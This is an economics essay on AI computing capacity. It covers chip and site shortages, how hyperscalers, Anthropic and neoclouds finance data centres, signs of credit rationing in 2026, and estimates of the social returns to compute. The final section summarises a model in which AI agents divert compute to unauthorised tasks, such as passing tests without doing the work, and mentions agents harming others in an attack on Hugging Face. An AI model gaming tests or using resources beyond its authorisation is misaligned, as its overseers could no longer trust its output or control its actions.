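Millward's account of the call makes the remark less clear-cut. Tan also said that demand exceeded the roughly $115 billion of AI chip sales he forecast for 2027 and that Broadcom would work to improve supply. He blamed late deployment on the memory shortage as well as on late buildings, which means part of the delay he described was a shortage of other companies' chips. Broadcom doesn't sell memory, so it could have finished processors ready while its customers waited for the HBM or server memory to go with them.

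He expected to ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years, but he didn't assume that customers would have all 30 GW of them running by then. Broadcom can record a sale long before anyone uses the chip, so a chip maker's revenue is a poor guide to how much computing capacity has come online.

Huang's emphasis moved the other way. In March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he was fairly comfortable about Nvidia's suppliers and most wanted land, power and buildings to become available faster. Asked which input was the real limit, he said they were all close: "You couldn't double anything, really." By August, Nvidia expected supply to hold it back until at least the end of its next financial year. Neoclouds may have contributed to this shift, as Nvidia expected those using its chips to have 8 GW installed by the end of 2026, up from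 about 3 GW a year earlier.

Chip rents don't show whether chips or sites are scarce, because a shortage of either would raise them. Idle chips and idle sites are better evidence, and there are examples of both. Microsoft had chips that it couldn't plug in, and Supermicro's revenue came in low partly because its customers were short of power and cooling. Some ordinary companies wait most of a year for servers for their own buildings. Large cloud companies reserve chips years ahead and then run out of sites, while a small buyer with a room ready may have no chips reserved.

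A rough comparison suggests that site delays are the larger problem in 2026. If Sightline Climate is right that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW due this year will be late, delays will hold up 5 to 8 GW, compared with the 2.7 GW that Nvidia's shortfall would equip in 2027. The two figures cover different years, and the larger one includes data centres that won't run AI. Late sites will also still need chips when they open, so much of the capacity that slips from 2026 will add to demand for memory in 2027, which SK hynix expects to be the worst year.

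Chips and sites are therefore both close to running out, and more of one without the other would add little computing capacity. Cheaper loans to data-centre owners can't produce more of either by 2027. They could help from about 2028, but mainly if owners used the money to sign longer binding purchase contracts for memory and processors than they do now.

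## Whether capital itself has become scarce

More money cannot bring much extra power or many extra chips into use before about 2028. But a campus that opens in 2028 needs financing a year or two earlier, and lenders became reluctant in late 2026, just as builders were trying to raise that money.

Capital is expensive when borrowers can get it only at a high interest rate. Under credit rationing, lenders refuse to lend more even at a higher rate, for instance because they think a borrower who accepts such a rate will probably default.

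Expensive capital hurts AI projects less than one might expect. At a required return of 12%, a fully equipped megawatt has to bring in about $12.8 million a year to recover its cost, before electricity. At 15% it has to bring in $14.0 million, only 9% more, because equipment that lasts five years has to earn back its price quickly at any interest rate. Electricity raises the 15% figure to $14.7 million. A neocloud with a five-year contract at $18 million per megawatt a year would still build, while one that can get only Nscale's average of $13.45 million would not. A higher cost of capital therefore stops the least profitable projects, while credit rationing can stop the $18 million project too.

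### What the largest companies spend and how they pay for it

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest builders plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The third-quarter free cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese news report, which cautions that the companies calculate them differently.

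| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Over twelve months the four still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a listed company. Part of its third-quarter deficit came from a $5.2 billion European fine and an inventory of chips that it intends to sell.

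The fourth quarter should be much worse. To meet its plan for the year, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in those three months, but its operations brought in about $33 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, and its operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders, these four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

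A company that spends more on data centres than it earns may be making a good investment, since it pays for them at the start and collects the revenue over years. But it needs other people's money to do so. Microsoft is an exception for now, because it has been shorter of sites than of funds. It had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter but spent $45 billion because outside developers delivered capacity late.

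### From cash to debt, and then to shares

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described the change as early as January in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). They wrote that the big technology companies had long carried less debt than other firms because their profits paid for their investment. The data centres had become too expensive for profits to cover, so the companies were turning to bonds, leases and loans.

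Private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had grown quickly from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all their lending, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. At the start of 2026, these funds did not treat AI as a special risk. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers, and their loans ran for about as long.

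Aldasoro and colleagues found that hard to reconcile with AI companies' very high share prices. They suggested that either lenders underestimated the risk or shareholders overestimated the profits. But both groups could be right, because shareholders, unlike lenders, gain from a small chance of enormous profits. The sample is also a poor guide to data centres. It includes companies that a data vendor classes under AI, big data or cloud technology, and their average loan was $169 million, which would pay for about three megawatts of data centre capacity.

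The pattern is similar in bonds, but the sums are larger. The hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of debt a year from 2021 to 2024, $121 billion in 2025 and about $170 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. They also have $822 billion of future lease obligations, according to the bond manager PIMCO. Alphabet alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in later years. These commitments matter to lenders because the companies will have to pay for them from the same cash that covers interest.

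Aldasoro and colleagues doubted that companies would sell many new shares, because they considered share sales slow, costly and unpopular with existing owners. Alphabet then raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold another $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, along with $28.7 billion of notes. Alphabet could clearly still raise money, but it was selling shares as well as borrowing to do so.

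### How Anthropic financed its chips

On 12 August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued that finance was not the immediate limit. It examined Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were relying on growth that had not yet happened.

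The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform, not Anthropic, borrows this money from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo. It buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

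The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much before the equipment that secures the debt is in place. Epoch AI expects them to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027.

The vehicle sold its debt in three tranches, groups of lenders with different claims.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
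| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what A1 and A2 are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. Otherwise it provides no cash. Broadcom has a reason to take the risk because it sells more chips if the deal goes ahead.

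### What the backstop was worth

A2 pays 2.75 percentage points less than B, partly because of Broadcom's promise and partly because A2 lenders are repaid before B lenders.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when all $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks sold for $32 billion. Because A1 and A2 are repaid first, they would receive their full $30 billion without any help from Broadcom, and B would receive $2 billion of its $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $15 billion, A1 and A2 would receive all of it, Broadcom would pay them the missing $15 billion, and B would receive nothing.

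The 2.75-point gap reflects the value of both the backstop and being first in line. Being first in line can't have negative value, so the backstop is worth at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion of A2 when fully drawn. Epoch AI therefore calls the gap an upper bound.

The bound depends on B costing 8.5% with or without Broadcom, which might be wrong. If Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying rent, some of the rent could reach the B lenders, so they may already be accepting a slightly lower rate because of its presence. It is also easier to find buyers for $4.5 billion of risky debt than for $34.5 billion. Without the backstop, the last few billions might have cost far more than 8.5%, or nobody might have lent them at all. A difference in interest rates can't measure that effect, which is the one that matters most for credit rationing.

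### Five data centres and Google's support

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity at different sites to house the chips. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf has to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it receives it, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The $3.2 billion of debt still carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of late construction and partly to the limits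 of Google's promise.

Epoch AI concludes that large investors will lend against a lab's future payments, at least if an established company takes some of the risk. Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt, so the deal is better evidence that investors trust Broadcom than that they trust Anthropic. Investors still lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, a large sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue at the time.

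This financing model may also be hard to expand. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first on a platform for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same amounts per gigawatt, 20 GW would take up to $690 billion of debt. Broadcom would back roughly $600 billion, about five times the AI chip sales it forecasts for 2027. Epoch AI expects later deals to be cheaper as lenders see the first payments arrive. But the racks will still be arriving in 2027, so lenders deciding on capacity for 2028 will have only a short payment record.

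A study of closed deals also leaves out the ones that failed. Early in 2026 the investment firm Blue Owl tried to raise $4 billion of debt for a CoreWeave data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and lenders turned it down, according to Powerloom's *The First Fissures*. "We saw it. We passed," one of them told Business Insider. So some projects could not get money in the same months that Anthropic's could.

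### Borrowing became dearer before the autumn

By July, bond investors had already become less willing to buy hyperscalers' debt. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that they placed nearly five dollars of orders for each dollar of hyperscaler bonds on offer in February, but less than two in July. The ratio for investment-grade bonds as a whole fell by only about 0.5. To sell $25 billion of bonds, Amazon had to offer up to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on the longest ones.

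Even so, with two dollars of orders for every dollar of bonds, Amazon could borrow all it wanted, though it paid more to do so. In August, *Debt markets preach caution on AI as bubble worries grow* (Fu and Gaw, 2026) also described a rising cost of debt for data centres and linked it to doubts about AI's profits.

Two days before Epoch AI published its study, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to Saxo's *From Nvidia to Wall Street* (2026). The partnerships suggest that Nvidia's customers could not raise money easily. In some places, local markets were already too small, and Stan (2026) reported in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* that Saudi banks could not fund the projects before them.

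### October and November 2026

Then the bad news came quickly. OpenAI cut its fundraising target by a third, to $20 billion. S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative because of the company's negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. Ma also cites the head of technology lending at a large European bank, who said the bank had almost reached its lending limit for the sector. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, called the competition for capital the fiercest of his career. His company supplies capital, so he has an interest in the matter, as do Hock Tan and Jensen Huang, who had given similar warnings.

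Meta announced that it would raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. It began with about $35 billion of common stock and convertible preferred stock, according to Reuters' *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (2026). Hoffman (2026) reports in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that about $60 billion is to come from new nonvoting shares, so Zuckerberg would keep control.

Meta held over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. At the shortfall its plan implies for the fourth quarter, that would last only three to five quarters. Meta said in its filing that it had enough for current needs but wanted to raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If other companies reason the same way, they will all raise money early, and some of the scarcity in October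 may have come from companies rushing to raise money before it became harder to get.

OpenAI's round may have been smaller because investors would not put in more at any price, or because they would not pay the price OpenAI was asking for its shares. In the second case, OpenAI might have raised the full $30 billion at a lower valuation, and capital would have been expensive for it rather than unavailable.

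The clearest report of rationing came on 9 November, just after share prices had fallen sharply and the Democrats had won Congress, which made tighter rules for data centres more likely. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) cites bankers who said that some lenders had become reluctant within days to finance further deals, even those backed by companies such as Anthropic and Google. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that debt investors' books had "become full".

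The reluctance Reuters reported bears directly on Epoch AI's case, because Google's backing was supposed to bring in lenders. But the report relies on a few unnamed people speaking in a bad week, and Reuters named no guaranteed deal that had failed.

Most news since then has been of lenders becoming more cautious. In mid-November, banks were reducing their loans and asking for higher rates, according to The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026). El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reports that at the end of the month, banks held back large loans for data centres in Asia because new American limits on chips might hurt the borrowers. This caution is easy to justify, because a data centre that can't legally get its chips can't pay its debts.

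### Which borrowers could still get money

Strong companies kept borrowing through the autumn. By early November Microsoft had raised $25 billion of debt and SpaceX had closed $40 billion, although investors had already been pricing SpaceX's bonds like junk in July. The extra cost is small for the hyperscalers. The gap between the yields on their ten-year bonds and on government bonds had widened by about 0.5 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.2 for high-quality industrial companies. If a hyperscaler paid an extra half point on all its capital, each megawatt would have to earn about 1.5% more revenue. Goldman Sachs expects lenders to keep funding the hyperscalers, with their debt issuance rising from $250 billion in 2026 to $420 billion in 2027.

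Oracle is in a weaker position. Fortune (2026) puts Oracle's cash outflow at $23.7 billion in its last financial year and its debt at nearly $130 billion, with another $260 billion of leases that have not started. In early November it was planning to raise $20 billion by selling shares and bonds.

Borrowing had become very expensive for neoclouds. CoreWeave paid $536 million of net interest in the first quarter on about $24.9 billion of debt, or roughly 8.6% a year. By October one of its bonds yielded more than 15%. Parekh cites a *New York Times* report that bond investors saw a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations, but this figure adds little information beyond the yield itself. If government bonds pay 5% and lenders lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, a 15% yield breaks even at a default risk of about 17% a year, or 60% over five years. This calculation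 assumes that all of the extra yield compensates lenders for expected defaults, so it can't show whether willing lenders were also scarce.

CoreWeave is still a worry because it leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents out the computing capacity for shorter periods. If its customers left when their contracts ended, it would owe rent for years afterwards.

Nebius is closer to the line between expensive capital and rationed capital. It considered selling high-yield bonds in September and dropped the idea in October, but that same month it got a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured on its assets. Lenders wanted more protection and lent once they had it. Nebius has still raised only about a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 GW.

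SB Energy's decision to postpone its share sale does not by itself show that capital markets have failed, because the company would be a risky investment. The developer, which SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to fulfil contracts worth $430 billion, but it has not yet finished a data centre. Most of the contracts are with OpenAI, whose own funding round had fallen short.

### Scarcity for everyone

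Early in 2026 Andrew Batson, head of data centre research at the property firm JLL, asked the question that gives Bisnow's *'Does All This Money Even Exist?'* its title, though he did not expect a shortfall soon. The venture capitalist Tunguz compares $4 trillion of new AI debt over five years with the markets that would have to absorb it. That debt would enlarge the American corporate bond market by 34%, or 6% a year, and is larger than the whole private credit market.

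So the money exists, but AI companies have to compete for it with other borrowers. The largest is the US government, whose deficit is heading for $2 trillion this fiscal year, two and a half times Tunguz's yearly average for AI. According to debtserious's *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, the government recently sold 30-year bonds at 5.216%, the highest rate since 2001, as investors worried about inflation and public finances. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss whether AI borrowing is pushing up the government's rates. If so, home buyers and factories are helping to pay for the data centres through higher interest rates on their loans.

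High interest rates for all borrowers mean that savings are limited and more projects are competing for them, not that the market has failed. Public support for AI borrowers would not create new savings, so it would mostly divert them from other uses. Chinese technology companies borrowed $38 billion in 2026 at an average of 1.9%, about three points below American rates, but they still lack the chips they need.

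### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

Most of the disagreement arises because the sources describe different times. Anthropic arranged its finance when lenders were keen, and Epoch AI published its study before issuance of AI debt reached its September low. The gloomier reports come from October and November. Differences between borrowers explain some of the rest. Bank of America's view that capital was ample applied only to strong or guaranteed borrowers, while CoreWeave's bonds were in distress.

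Only the reluctance that Reuters reported in November conflicts with Epoch AI's account. If lenders keep refusing deals that Google guarantees, the mechanism Epoch AI describes has stopped working for new projects. If they were only nervous for a few weeks after share prices fell, their reluctance matters much less. Lenders have often returned after a scare, but there are no December figures for guaranteed deals yet to show whether they have this time.

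The tightening should have little effect on the capacity that opens in 2027. Anthropic's lenders have already committed their $34.5 billion and will release it as the racks arrive, while late sites and scarce memory limit most other builders. The tightening could instead reduce the capacity that companies start building now for 2028 and 2029, when new factories and power plants should allow faster construction if someone finances it.

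### Market failure or a correct response to risk

Several of the risks lenders named in 2026 were specific and real, including the American chip limits, possible moratoriums and CoreWeave's mismatched leases. The argument for a market failure rests mainly on banks reaching their lending limits for the industry, because a bank at its limit turns down the next project however good it is. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centres rose from 8% to 12% of commercial property lending in three years.

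Even those limits have a purpose. If AI revenue disappoints, many borrowers will default together, and a bank with a quarter of its loans in data centres could fail with them. The waste occurs only if other investors, most obviously insurers and pension funds, have room for a sound project and still don't fund it, perhaps because they have never assessed one.

Better data could separate the explanations.

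| What to compare | If lenders are judging risk correctly | If sound projects are going without |
|---|---|---|
| Offers for the same project from banks near their limit and banks with room | all banks ask for more | banks with room offer the old terms, but cannot lend enough |
| Yields on debt that Google guarantees and on Google's own bonds | the gap follows construction risk and the terms of the guarantee | the gap widens with no change in either |
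| Projects with a site and chips but no loan | most lack a long contract with a reliable tenant | many have one |
| Later losses on loans made in late 2026 | about what the extra interest covers | much lower |

Comparing yields would be quickest, since anyone can follow the prices of guaranteed bonds. The others need banks' records of offers and refusals, which supervisors could collect but outsiders rarely see. Losses would take years to appear, and they might mislead. The Bank for International Settlements warned later in 2026, in a report that Fortune quotes, that a sudden withdrawal of finance could leave borrowers throughout the supply chain unable to pay. The resulting losses would then make the lenders' withdrawal seem justified, even though it had caused them.

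The published evidence so far shows that capital is expensive for weak borrowers and that some projects have been refused loans, but it shows little about whether those projects deserved the money. Poggi's full books are a reason to look for sound projects among those refused. Nobody has yet published a list of data centres that had power, chips and a reliable long-term tenant but could not get a loan.

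## Private and social returns to computing capacity

Even a lender that judged every risk correctly would turn away some data centres worth building. Lenders consider whether a project will earn enough to repay the loan, but its revenue can be well below or well above its value to society. Markets could therefore build too little or too much computing capacity, even when credit is easy.

### Benefits that nobody pays the investor for

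Suppose a small firm would pay up to $500 for a contract review, and an AI service does it for $20. The firm gains $480 in user surplus, the benefit users receive above what they pay. The data centre's owner receives at most the $20. AI services can also benefit people who never use them, for instance when a researcher uses one to find a drug that other companies later improve. Economists call these benefits spillovers.

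Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) gives the classic reason to expect large spillovers from a technology like AI. Many industries use a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the computer, and each improvement in it makes research in those industries more productive. If its makers and users deal only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late".

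Suppose a lab could improve its model at a cost of 10, and a software company could rebuild its product around the better model at a cost of 5. If both do so, the lab gets 9 and the software company gets 12, a total of 21 for a cost of 15, but neither step achieves anything alone. The lab would lose 1, so it does nothing, and the software company has no better model to build on. A payment of 3 from the software company to the lab would leave both better off, but a lab with thousands of customers can't negotiate a payment with each. Poor forecasts add to the problem, since neither side wants to spend before it knows what the other will have ready.

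This applies to AI only in part, because labs, cloud companies and chip designers don't just buy and sell but also sign long contracts and invest in one another. The shortfall should be worse among ordinary companies further down the chain. According to Gartner, many of them had not prepared their staff and processes for AI. But their shortfall is mostly in their own software and training, which more data centres wouldn't supply.

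The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. An innovator keeps about 7% of the gain at first, then imitators, expiring patents and better products erode its profit by 20% a year. If the gain lasts forever and future years are discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's share is worth 0.07 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or 2.2% of the total.

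Nordhaus's figure counts only profits above the normal return on capital, so it does not mean that investors collect two cents for every dollar of benefit. It is also an average over all innovations, and most of the gains from AI research will arrive whether or not anyone builds one more data centre. The case for more capacity depends on the benefit of the next gigawatt that its builders would not capture, and that gigawatt would serve customers who were unwilling to outbid others for existing capacity. A small share of the gain also does not discourage investors who expect a large one, and Nordhaus suspected that investors in the dot-com boom had made this mistake.

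### Profit taken from rivals

Business stealing works in the opposite direction. An investor gains profit by taking it from rivals, which adds nothing to society's total. Michael Spence compared the two effects in 1976. A seller can't collect everything its product is worth to buyers, which leads to too few products, but it also ignores the profit its rivals lose, which leads to too many. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that too many firms enter a market if they all sell the same product for more than it costs to make one more unit, each pays a fixed cost to set up, and each new firm reduces existing firms' sales. If products differ, a new firm also gives buyers more choice, so there can be too many firms or too few.

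Let *C* be the cost of a data centre, *R* its revenue, *B* the profit it takes from rivals and *U* the value users get beyond what they pay, all in present values. An investor builds if *R* is at least *C*, while society gains if *R* − *B* + *U* is at least *C*.

| | Data centre 1 | Data centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue | 95 | 105 |
| Profit taken from rivals | 30 | 30 |
| Unpaid user surplus | 40 | 20 |
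| Social value | 105 | 95 |
| Does the investor build it? | no | yes |
| Is it worth building? | yes | no |

When rents fall, part of what rival owners lose is money that users save. If there are already ten data centres and the first project lowers rents so that each earns 3 less, the owners lose 30 and their customers save 30, so there is no net gain or loss. The other 10 of the unpaid surplus is a real gain, because it goes to people who would otherwise have had no capacity. In the second case, customers save only 20 of the 30 that the rivals lose. The remaining 10 is profit on tenants who moved to the new building, so it adds to the investor's revenue but is not an overall gain. Falling rents alone therefore don't show that the industry has built too much.

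These effects change the right decision only for projects close to breaking even. If the first data centre earned 120, the investor would build it anyway. If it earned 85, its social value would be 95, and the investor would be right to refuse.

A new data centre takes fewer customers from its rivals when those rivals are full. Most data centres were full in the autumn of 2026, so a new one could serve customers who had been unable to get capacity. If capacity outgrows demand by 2029, a new data centre will take most of its customers from its rivals.

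### How quickly a model loses its market

Zhang and colleagues measured business stealing and unpaid surplus for AI models, in a study they revised in December 2026. They combined OpenRouter's weekly sales with prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, for 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version never changes after release, so any loss of value comes from competition. Because the tests changed over the years, the researchers used a statistical method from exam grading to put all versions on one scale of capability.

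A typical frontier version, one in the top tenth for capability at its release, lost 96% of its revenue share within a year of its first month on sale. Newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method, and price cuts by competitors accounted for almost none of the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, reached 18% of the platform's revenue and was below 1% a year after launch. The decline was fastest in programming, where a frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks, compared with seven months in role-play. In translation, share did not decline in the first year.

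A model version that loses market share can still keep most of its revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter grew so fast that a typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the same version would have earned 67% to 78% less.

Developers also keep much of what they learn, because their data, methods and partly trained models carry over to the next version. A lead over competitors shrinks by 39% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version's market share. Otherwise the investment would be hard to justify, because a version would need to be earning about $3 billion a year within a month of its launch to repay a $1 billion training run by itself.

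### The estimate that labs invest too little

Their demand model explains a version's market share by its capability and price:

ln(*sᵢ*/*s₀*) = *θkᵢ* − *λ* ln *pᵢ* + other features

Here *sᵢ* is the version's share of tokens, *kᵢ* its capability and *pᵢ* its price. The outside option, with share *s₀*, consists of free and minor models, and in the theory it is an open model that anyone can run at cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate *θ* at 2.74, so a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a version's share by about 15. They estimate *λ*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price, at 0.69.

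Under the model, if the frontier advances at rate *g*, an unchanged version should lose share at the rate *θ*(1 − *sᵢ*)*g*. With the estimated values, this is 94% a year. A separate calculation that uses neither *θ* nor *g* gives 92%, which supports the model.

For a developer that improves its model, the ratio of business stealing to unpaid user surplus is

*B*/*U* = *λϖ*(1 − *s₀* − *s*)

where *ϖ* is the profit margin and *s* the developer's market share. If developers set the most profitable price given their rivals' prices, *λϖ* equals 1/(1 − *s*). With an outside option of 19% and three leading developers with 27% each, the ratio is then 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. Business stealing is about three-quarters of unpaid user surplus, almost exactly as in the first data centre above. An improvement worth 100 to the developer is worth 117 to society, so developers invest too little.

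The 0.74 ratio is less informative than it looks, because this pricing rule puts the ratio below 1 whenever the outside option has any customers, regardless of the other data. When customers switch from an open model sold at cost, no seller loses profit, and the economic model counts their gain in full.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio without the pricing rule, using several estimates of *λ* and margins of 40% to 80%, and get values from 0.15 to 0.89. At an 80% margin, the ratio would exceed 1 only if *λ* were above 2.3, while their estimates run from 0.69 to about 2. The lowest estimate is doubtful because it implies that most developers could earn more by raising their prices. The margins are also uncertain, since they come from open models that outside companies can host, and nobody outside the leading labs can observe those labs' margins. Still, every combination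 gives too little investment, so within this model the finding of underinvestment is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

The result is about better AI models, and it applies only partly to data centres. Developers in the economic model improve capability by buying computing, so the result supports more computing for research. OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research computing in 2025 and another $8.0 billion on inference, which the result doesn't cover. A data centre also keeps its value much better than a model version does, because the same racks can run whichever model comes next.

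### What racing adds

The estimate assumes that rivals don't change their plans when one developer invests more. In practice they watch each other closely, because getting ahead or falling behind can change their market share a lot. In the demand model, a developer with 27% of the market rises to 46% if it gets 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals and drops to 14% if it falls equally far behind.

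Suppose two equal labs each spend an extra 30 on computing to get ahead of the other, and neither succeeds. If their better models give users benefits worth 80 that they don't pay for, society gains 20 after subtracting the labs' combined spending of 60. If those benefits are worth 20, society loses 40. Each lab makes the same choice in both cases because it bases its decision on its own position.

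Zhang and colleagues also simulate a race in which two developers decide each month whether to pay for a new release. If a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer makes four releases a year. A cartel would make three per developer, and a planner who also counted users' benefits would make twelve. If a release costs 4%, the numbers fall to 1.5, 1.3 and 4. In both cases, rivalry makes the developers release more often than a cartel would, but less often than the planner would.

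The simulation is only weak evidence about a race to build data centres. In it, research advances at a fixed rate however much the developers spend, so they compete over when to release the results of that research. For costs between 1% and 3%, the simulation also produces no stable pattern in which each developer's plan is the best response to the other's.

Gui and Dai suggest that competition may not always increase the use of computing. In their model, a dominant developer has the strongest incentive to expand on carbon-intensive power because it keeps most of the profit. A competitor lowers the return on extra capability, so each developer gives more weight to energy costs. But when the market is valuable enough, even competing developers decide how far to expand based on potential revenue.

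### Emissions and local costs

So far the comparison has left out people who neither sell nor use AI. Let *H* be the harm to them. A data centre is then worth building if *R* − *B* + *U* − *H* is at least *C*.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list many possible harms, including pressure on local water supplies, lost jobs, unpaid use of authors' and artists' work, and catastrophic risk. Some of these mainly redistribute money. If AI makes translation cheaper, for example, clients gain much of what translators lose. Faivre and Cen argue that tax revenue could go to the people who lose, which is compatible with wanting more data centres. They also cite Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that layoffs reduce demand for other companies' products, which would be an additional loss that the employer ignores.

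Emissions clearly harm others and are fairly easy to estimate. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid explain that the estimate should count emissions from the power plants that run more because of the new data centre, and that these plants may be much dirtier than the grid's average. In the United States they are mostly gas plants, and sometimes coal plants. Over a century, a megawatt-hour of gas power has the same warming effect as 885 pounds of carbon dioxide, and a megawatt-hour of coal power has the same effect as 2,089 pounds.

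A gigawatt running all year on gas power therefore causes about 3.5 million tonnes of emissions. Assuming each tonne does $200 of damage, the annual harm is $0.7 billion. The same gigawatt has to bring in about $13.5 billion a year to cover its costs, so the harm is about 5% of revenue, or 12% with coal. In the example, a harm of 5% would cancel the entire social gain from the first data centre, and coal power would make it a net loss to society.

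Local harms are harder to add up. Neighbours of some data centres describe a continuous hum. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in nearby communities. Under American guidance, outdoor noise is expected to become annoying at 55 decibels. The evidence comes from a handful of sites. Existing rules may also fail to account for costs that vary by place and hour. For example, a data centre in a dry region may not pay the full cost of the water it uses.

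### Risks from AI itself

A larger harm could come from what AI agents do with computing capacity. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that hand their capacity to AI agents. The agents use some of it for a task the companies never authorised, such as passing a performance test without doing the work it was meant to measure. In the model, the more capacity all agents divert, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as an example of agents harming others outside their own company.

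An agent diverts capacity up to the point where

*m* Π*ₐ* = *ψ*/(*b₀* + *b*)

On the left, Π*ₐ* is the profit from one more unit of useful computing, and *m* is the fraction of profit the company expects to keep after possible losses. The right side is the agent's reward for diverting one more unit. This reward depends on how much the agent cares about the unauthorised task, *ψ*, and falls as diverted capacity, *b*, grows. The constant *b₀* sets how fast the reward falls.

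Price changes partly limit how much computing the agents divert from useful work. If all the agents divert more, companies need fewer workers to go with the remaining useful computing, so wages fall. Lower wages make useful work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. The risk of a common loss weakens this effect because it reduces the company's expected profit but not the agent's reward for passing the test.

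Each investor in this economy takes wages and the common risk as given. When all investors expand together, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which reduces output directly and encourages still more diversion. A small coordinated cut in capacity therefore raises welfare. In Pinter's numerical example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity, where the marginal cost is 0.200 and the marginal social benefit is 0.141. The best amount is about 0.86 units, 14% less. This result holds only if each extra unit of diversion, by raising the risk, leads to less than one further unit. If the feedback is stronger, a small increase in capacity is better than a cut.

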